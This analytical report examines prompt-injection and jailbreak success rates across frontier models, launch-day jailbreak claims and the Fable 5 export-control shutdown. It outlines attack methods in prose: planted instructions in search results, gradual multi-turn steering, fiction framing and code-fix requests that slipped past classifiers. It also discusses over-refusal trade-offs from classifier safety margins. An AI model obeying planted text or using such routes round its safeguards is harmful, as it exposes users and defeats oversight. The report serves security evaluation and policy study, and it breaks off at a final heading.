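A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. With fifteen attempts, the risk was about ten times as high.

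Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and reported big improvements. Anthropic ran this comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but OpenAI found a higher attack success rate for Sol, 27.0% within 15 attempts, on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. The most likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red protected Sol from similar attacks but much less from attacks that people wrote. However, Wallace and colleagues found that Sol's generation resisted every human attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, which suggests that the later attacks were harder or less familiar.

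The 1,810 attacks come from rounds that ran up to April 2026, and OpenAI released Sol in July. A developer that tested its model with the newest human attacks alongside its own automated ones could have found the weakness before launch without more testing time, although fixing it might have taken much longer.

Astra's rate on the larger set was 8.5%, or 31% of Sol's. That can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. But Sol was tested on both, so it provides a rough common reference. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the same attacks, so Opus 5 is probably harder to hijack than Astra.

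Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more on injection resistance than on any of its other safety tests for agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios that users meet, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of the scenarios users meet. Attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't think of.

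Google has published much less. When VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in 2026, it found no injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had only one score, for connectors, while Anthropic's for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent and gave rates for repeated attempts on three of them. The replayed competition attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which is some outside evidence of Google's progress. But the newer model hadn't been a target in the competition, so nobody had tailored attacks to it.

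### Flaws in the model and flaws in the product

An injection usually succeeds because the model follows the planted text and the product around it fails to prevent the damage. Vendy's model accepted a message supposedly from an administrator, but the software could still have checked who sent it and blocked the price change.

In an early case recounted by Blockchain News, the Guardian reported in December 2024 that indirect injection worked on ChatGPT's search tool, which OpenAI had launched at the end of October. Text that a user pasted in could already mislead the model, but search let strangers supply such text themselves.

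EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was more clearly a product flaw, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Cross, an attacker could use indirect injection to take data out of Copilot without the user doing anything. Microsoft had already been selling Copilot for over a year when the flaw was found.

Anthropic's Chrome extension, first released as a research preview in 2025, is the best-measured example of a product that launched with weak safeguards. Anthropic later compared the original safeguards with improved ones, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment.

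| Model | No added safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, and the improved ones stopped about 86%. With the original safeguards, switching to the stronger model would have cut the attack success rate from 10.8% to 7.6%. Improving the safeguards on the weaker model cut it to 1.9%. In this product, the state of the safeguards at launch mattered more than the choice of model.

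### Training the model or limiting what it can do

Because some attacks work on so many models, Dziemian and colleagues argue that developers should limit what agents can do as well as train them. To steal data, for instance, an attacker needs an agent that reads the attacker's text, can access private information and can send information out. If software outside the model blocks any of these, the theft fails however persuasive the text is. The system can also plan its steps from the user's request alone, before it opens any email, so that nothing in an email can add a step.

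OpenAI already uses one such limit, a feature called Safe Url that checks whether a link would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If it would, the user sees what the agent would send and has to approve it, or else the software blocks the action, according to Blockchain News. This protects the user even after an attacker has manipulated the model, provided that the check detects the leak and the user reads the warning.

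Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and an agent that can't act on anything it reads can't do much of what people want. Limits also don't help when the harmful action is one the task requires, such as an email assistant marking messages as read. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, a user asked for a PDF programme for a children's flag-football camp, and a planted search result contained an instruction to include directions for wiring the fees to the attacker's account. GPT-5.1 included them. Restricting permissions would not have prevented this, because the task was to write the PDF, but GPT-5.6 identified the instruction as an attack and ignored it.

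A compromise is to tell the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI tested such a policy on workplace tasks where confusing instructions and permissions made it easy to cause harm by accident. The policy reduced Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so better training achieved more than the policy did. But the policy works only if the model follows it, and an injection might override it. A payment system that requires the user to press a button doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions.

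Hard limits make the most sense for payments, deletions and sending private data, where one mistake can be serious and hard to undo. Even at Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker whose text reached 100,000 agents could expect about 210 successes. OpenAI expects to be working on prompt injection "for years to come". For most other actions, training is better because it keeps the agent useful.

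Hard limits also suit a fast release schedule. A rule that blocks unapproved payments works the same way with any model, so developers can test it months before a new model is ready. They can't test the effect of training until the model is nearly finished.

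## Jailbreaks reported in the first days after launch

People outside a company usually learn about a jailbreak from a news report soon after launch. These reports appear long before any controlled comparison, but the people making the claims choose which model to attack, when to stop and what to publish.

The security firm NeuralTrust jailbroke xAI's Grok 4 two days after its release, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. A month later, the firm jailbroke GPT-5 within a day, SecurityWeek reported in *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. That same week, a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019 within hours, Gülen (2025) reported in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*.

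Some later claims give times in minutes. AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, claimed to have jailbroken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025). The company claimed to have bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes in a press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026). Promptfoo, which makes software for testing models, reports in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) that its first critical finding on GPT-5.2 came after five minutes.

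The newest reports concern the Kimi models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. The security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of them in July 2026, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested another for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026).

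| Model | Released | Claimed time | Claimed by | What the claimant reported | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 2 days after release | NeuralTrust | Molotov cocktail manual; some drug and toxin answers | None known |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | By 6 August 2025 | Hours after release | Pliny the Liberator | Screenshots on methamphetamine, a nerve agent and malware | None known |
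| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within 24 hours of release | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Molotov cocktail and bomb answers | Not by OpenAI, but two firms got similar results |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 5 minutes of work | AIM Intelligence | Answers on smallpox, sarin and explosives | None known |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 5 minutes after set-up | Promptfoo | Drug synthesis, smuggling advice, grooming scripts, insults | OpenAI's own tests also found weaker resistance |
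| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026, by AIM's account | 30 minutes | AIM Intelligence | Answers on sarin, smallpox and anthrax | None known |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | By July 2026 | Found in July 2026 | Mindgard | Advice on biological weapons and assassinations | Moonshot opened an internal review |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 9 November 2026 | Reported 9 November 2026 | FAR.AI | Harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests | None known |

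The reported jailbreak times aren't comparable because the testers measured them differently. NeuralTrust and Pliny counted from release. AIM's five minutes for Gemini is how long the work took, and the press reported it about two weeks after launch. Promptfoo counted from 10:24 a.m., when it began adding support for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released the model at about 10:00, so Promptfoo's first critical finding came about 29 minutes after release. AIM's "30 minutes following its release" could mean 30 minutes after launch or 30 minutes of work.

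The developers' replies also leave much unclear. OpenAI answered the GPT-5 reports with a general statement about improving its safeguards. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in internal tests. That may be true, but a model with a high refusal rate can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when Struppek and colleagues used one fixed attack.

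### GPT-5 and the Molotov cocktail

NeuralTrust got GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail in three messages, and Tenable, another security firm, did it in four, according to SC World. Both steered the model gradually. NeuralTrust hid the subject in a story, while Tenable used questions about history, and each then asked the model to expand on what it had already written. NeuralTrust says none of its messages was openly malicious.

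The output was close to trivial, since a Molotov cocktail is a simple petrol bomb that people have made since the 1930s without help from a language model. Testers often ask for instructions for making one to show that a jailbreak works, presumably because models are supposed to refuse and an answer does little harm. But such an answer doesn't show whether the same steering would get the model to explain something much more dangerous.

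NeuralTrust's results on Grok 4 suggest that steering works less well on more serious requests. Its attack succeeded 67% of the time on requests about Molotov cocktails, 50% on methamphetamine and 30% on toxic substances. SecurityWeek doesn't give the number of attempts, so chance may explain part of the difference.

GPT-5 was also better protected where the possible harm was greatest. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI tested the model with OpenAI before release and found its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The testers still found a way past all the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI mitigated it before launch. Pre-release testing therefore dealt with a far more serious problem than the one that made the news. Reports after launch don't show this benefit, because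 they cover only what testers missed or the developer chose not to fix.

The third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5 without a safety-related system prompt and scored it 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. With a basic one, the scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. Most companies would add some instructions before giving a model to customers, so the higher scores are probably closer to normal use, though still poor.

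SPLX also got GPT-5 to respond to a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. SecurityWeek's quotation from the reply ends with a promise to explain exactly how, which suggests that the model didn't refuse but doesn't prove that it gave usable instructions.

### How GPT-5.2 went from 4.3% to 78.5%

Promptfoo's scan tested GPT-5.2 for 43 categories of unwanted behaviour. The software sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, and 9 of 210 succeeded (4.3%). It then used two automated jailbreak strategies on the same kinds of request. The single-turn strategy rewrote a request in several ways and succeeded in 122 of 200 cases (61.0%). The multi-turn strategy worked towards the request over several messages, adjusting to the replies, and succeeded in 161 of 205 cases (78.5%).

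Promptfoo's success rate is easy to misread because it counts attacks rather than individual prompts. Promptfoo sent 4,229 prompts, which it calls probes, and grouped them into attacks. It counted an attack as successful if any of its probes produced forbidden output. If each direct request used one probe, the other 4,019 probes were spread over 405 jailbreak attacks, or about ten each. If each successful attack stopped at its first success, the success rate per probe was about 7%.

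The comparison with 4.3% is therefore uneven, because the direct requests had one try and the jailbreaks had about ten. Suppose Promptfoo had also sent each direct request ten times. With an average chance of 4.3% per try, the share that succeeded at least once would have been at most

$$1-(1-0.043)^{10}\approx 36\%,$$

and probably much less, since the model would have refused some requests every time. So the strategies did make the model easier to break, but by less than the jump from 4.3% to 78.5% suggests.

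Promptfoo had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. When it repeated the scan the same day with a low level of reasoning, the success rate fell to 61.8% for multi-turn attacks and 55.1% for single-turn ones. The rate fell even though the program, which kept trying when an attack failed, used about a third more probes.

The overall percentage doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. The 43 categories include chemical weapons and child exploitation, but also profanity, politics and unverifiable claims, with roughly five requests in each. Promptfoo's published examples range from a rude acrostic about Elon Musk to instructions for making the drug MDMA and scripts for grooming children, which are both serious failures. An automated grader judged the answers, and people also reviewed those in the most critical categories. The weakest categories that Promptfoo names include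 impersonation, sexual content and harassment, but not weapons.

### Who publishes jailbreaks, and why

Most of those claiming jailbreaks are security firms, and a jailbreak on launch day is good advertising for them. AIM Intelligence sells automated red teaming and filters, and its press release lists OpenAI among its partners and clients. Promptfoo's post ends with instructions for running its software and an invitation to request the full report.

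Checking a claim matters more when its source has a commercial motive, though the motive doesn't make the claim false. Promptfoo published its settings, so anyone can repeat the scan. AIM published neither its prompts nor its full results for Gemini 3 Pro, and Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* points out that the severity is impossible to judge without them. AIM had good reason not to publish instructions for producing smallpox, but it could have asked an outside expert to check them. Without such a check, its description of the steps as "viable" is hard to accept. Mindgard claimed less than AIM, and Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard didn't establish whether Kimi's advice would work.

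Some independent evidence makes AIM's claim about Gemini more plausible. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI asked several models to persuade people of extreme ideas, including support for mass murder. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with the clearly harmful ones. But writing propaganda is a very different task from explaining how to produce a virus, and a developer may guard against the second much more closely.

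Hobbyists seem to work mostly for reputation. Gülen reports that by August 2025 Pliny had been jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half, and more than 10,000 people had starred his public collection of prompts. OpenAI launched its open-weight models alongside a $500,000 red-teaming challenge, but Pliny posted his results publicly, which probably hurt his chances of a prize.

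Jailbreak prompts also matter less for those models, because anyone who downloads them can train them to stop refusing. OpenAI had prepared for this by fine-tuning the larger model for worst-case misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result stayed below its high-risk thresholds. If that conclusion was right, Pliny's jailbreak added little danger, and spending more time testing the refusals would have made little difference.

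Paid bug-bounty hunters usually report to the developer in private, so many of their successes never reach the press. Academics publish their findings, but often months later, when the developer may have replaced the model. Their papers are more useful for measuring how often attacks work because they normally count failed attempts too.

Going public can also be the best way to get a response. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026, wrote again a week later, and published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment that month.

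### From "broken in a day" to "released too early"

How soon somebody jailbreaks a model depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose one person working alone would need 50 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 500 people start at launch, the first success will come after six minutes on average. For a model ten times as hard to jailbreak, the average would be an hour. News reports would describe both models as broken on the first day, although one is far more robust.

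People rarely report jailbreak attempts that fail. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, from a public contest in 2025, is unusual in counting every conversation. Attackers broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, in 1,636 of 112,513 conversations, or 1.45%. That was the lowest rate among the leading models listed. Even at that rate, about 160 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, and a popular model gets far more attempts than that on its first day.

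A jailbreak on the first day is weak evidence that a model was tested hastily. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of hastily tested models and 95% of carefully tested ones are jailbroken within a day. Someone who initially thought hasty and careful testing equally likely should then raise the probability of hasty testing from 50% to only 51% after seeing a jailbreak.

A launch without reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model is robust if few people had access to it. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first. No first-day jailbreak seems to have made the news. Astra's stronger refusals may be one reason, but another may be that fewer people could attack it.

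Jailbreaks that use old techniques are better evidence of poor preparation. NeuralTrust's Grok 4 attack combined two published methods. Microsoft had described one, Crescendo, in April 2024, 15 months before the launch. NeuralTrust had published the other, Echo Chamber, 16 days before the launch. Neither method was always enough alone, and xAI may not have tried them together, but it had plenty of time to train the model against Crescendo. OpenAI had 45 days between the publication of Echo Chamber and the release of GPT-5.

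DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in 2026, was vulnerable to an unmodified public jailbreak for its predecessor, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI report. Trying that attack before launch would have taken minutes, so a short testing window can't explain the failure. Either the developer didn't try the attack or it released the model without fixing the problem.

Some developers knew about a weakness and released the model anyway. According to Promptfoo, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 shows that the Instant version scored 0.878 on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, compared with 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI's tests had found the decline, so more testing time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to fix the model.

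AIM likewise attributes its near-universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6 to a choice by Anthropic. To help legitimate researchers, Anthropic had the model refuse fewer questions about AI safety research, and the refusal rate fell from about 60% to 14%. If AIM is right, the weakness was a side effect of reducing unnecessary refusals. But AIM published no comparison that would show the change was responsible.

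The conclusions people draw from a jailbreak should also depend on how serious it is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives 0 to 3 points each for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak gets no points for capability gain if attackers could do the same thing with existing tools. By the same reasoning, instructions for a Molotov cocktail would get a zero, while working help with a nerve agent could rate very high. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against using the scale before then.

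### A hundredfold difference between models

Jailbreaks in the first days after launch are common enough that a company adopting a new model should expect one, whatever the developer says about its testing. But some models are much harder to jailbreak than others, and reports of the first success don't show this difference.

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four leading models by running the same automated attacks on each. Its software broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. This cost, unlike the time until someone first publicly claims a jailbreak, doesn't depend on how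 many people are trying.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

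The $14,000 figure applies only to this software. AISI's experts, who had special access, had jailbroken GPT-5.6 before its launch. FAR.AI also found that an expert attacker could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. Some of the building blocks for these attacks were in public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. The two weaker developers could therefore have found many of these flaws before launch without a long testing period. Fixing them might take much longer, since FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment.

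## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July 2026. It had only just come back into use. Three days after its release in June, the US government had put export controls on it because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had switched it off for all users. Most of the detailed evidence about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the jailbreak looking minor.

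### A wide safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. Both have the same parameters, so only the safeguards prevent Fable 5 users from accessing the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5. Two months earlier the company had said an equivalent system was too dangerous for general use, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

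Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual use covers work such as exploit development, which is done by both authorized security professionals and criminals. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. It would also like to allow many low-risk requests, but it blocks a large share of them because a classifier that stops only clearly dangerous requests will miss some that are disguised as harmless.

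Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

A wider margin blocks many more harmless requests because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones blocks 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 5%, the classifier blocks nine more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

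Fable 5 also had classifiers for biology and chemistry. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when testers counted refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked about two in five questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

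The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that fools the classifier only slightly may unblock only requests inside the margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow but harmful one. Much of the later dispute was about which of the two Amazon had found.

### Thousands of hours of testing

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. In the final weeks, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

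If the total was 3,000 hours, finding no universal jailbreak would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,000 hours of similar testing. However, many of those hours may have come from testers less skilled than AISI's, who developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes this result from Anthropic's launch document. Anthropic presumably judged the technique too limited to count as universal, since it includes AISI among the testers who found no universal jailbreak.

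Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is fair, since the job takes specialists several days, but a criminal group or a government can also spend that long on it.

New attack methods can also make earlier test hours less informative. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak. The following month AISI published an automated search that works on closed models using only their replies, and CNAS says it made jailbreaks easier to find. Testing done before February is therefore weak evidence of how well the defences resist attackers who have the new method.

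### From launch to shutdown

Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 on 10 June, less than 24 hours after its release, according to the blog post *Fable 5 Pwned*. The alleged technique combined disguised characters with fiction. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, and said on 12 June that the potential jailbreaks it knew of had produced only harmless answers or minor findings. No one seems to have independently checked Pliny's claim.

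Amazon's report had far greater consequences. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share research on how to jailbreak the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is hard to see a commercial motive for damaging the company. A Politico source suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

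Accounts of what happened on Friday conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were about a jailbreak and only the later call was an ultimatum.

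At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

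### What the Amazon technique produced

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. If these results are right, anyone with access to those models could already get everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a replication.

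Anthropic has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. According to Willison, she read the report at Anthropic's request but says the company isn't paying her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response did not match the findings. She thinks the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

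Her argument also explains why the flaw was hard to dismiss. A request to fix the bugs in a program can look much the same whether those bugs are trivial or would escape most experts. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find the trivial bugs but not those most experts would miss, which Mythos 5 is better at finding than other models. Anthropic's comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not what the same technique would have found in harder code.

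The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses it aims to block. A demonstration for a minor, known vulnerability may do no harm, but it still seems to be the kind of output the classifiers should have stopped.

### The government's case

Officials had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from other models. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level set by Mythos, so none posed the same threat. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards can matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because an attacker who widens it has more to gain.

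White House AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that promptly fixing the problem or pausing the model would have prevented the order. Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, but it could have suspended the model, as it did that evening. A voluntary pause would have given both sides time to examine the report.

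Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If officials had good evidence of this, their hurry would be much easier to understand.

The remedy is harder to defend than the concern. It cut off allies and foreign residents of the United States, although nationality has little to do with whether someone will misuse a jailbreak. The letter contained no specific details of the threat. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. This objection is strong if the standard applies to every model, but weaker if it applies only to those as capable as Mythos.

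### The new classifier

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker needs.

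If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, and many blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns. The 1% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so a different way of disguising the same request could succeed more often.

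The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to the Miami Herald. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the shutdown.

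The new classifier refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris's argument would predict. Anthropic hasn't published how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the added refusals against the benefit. The company later narrowed the margin for biology, and in September it reversed part of its cyber policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that all users can now use the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers also raise fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 at launch, though more than those of Opus 5. Within three months of the shutdown, Anthropic openly allowed at least part of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get.

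### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes.

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
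| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the level determined by the sum but never lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as an example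 of CJS-4, and an answer that repeats a common tutorial on SQL injection as an example of CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used logging software. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, but if the technique had worked on nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth. The sum of the four scores might then have understated the danger of an unknown flaw in so much software, and reviewers could have raised the level.

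If somebody used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the result would be CJS-0, even if the jailbreak were public and worked on the first try. The same output would have helped an attacker in 2021, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also score CJS-0, because weaker models could produce all the same results. Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute, so the scale is poorly suited to settling that case, although Amazon's help in drafting it adds credibility. The zero rule also rewards shallow testing. If a researcher tries a technique only on easy code, it will find only easy vulnerabilities and score zero, even if it could have found harder ones elsewhere. A reviewer should therefore try the technique on harder targets before assigning a zero.

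CNAS proposed four different axes a few days before Anthropic published its draft. One, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, over several turns or through a long agent task. This axis would distinguish the AISI jailbreak as it stood after a few hours from the version that worked on agent tasks days later. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though ease of weaponisation may capture some of it.

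Resilient Cyber thinks the criteria are a good start but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used the basic score to decide what to repair first, although it didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach it.

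Companies that rate jailbreaks of their own models also have a reason to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but want an independent organisation to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. He and Barton-Cooper praise Anthropic's new reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which doesn't pay researchers but lets them publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

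The Frontier Model Forum's November draft has much the same four axes, but gives capability gain at most three points instead of four. Anthropic had already started to describe jailbreaks by severity, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is weaker than its June claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it would still be true if someone had found a universal jailbreak rated high but not critical.

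### Whether a longer testing window would have helped

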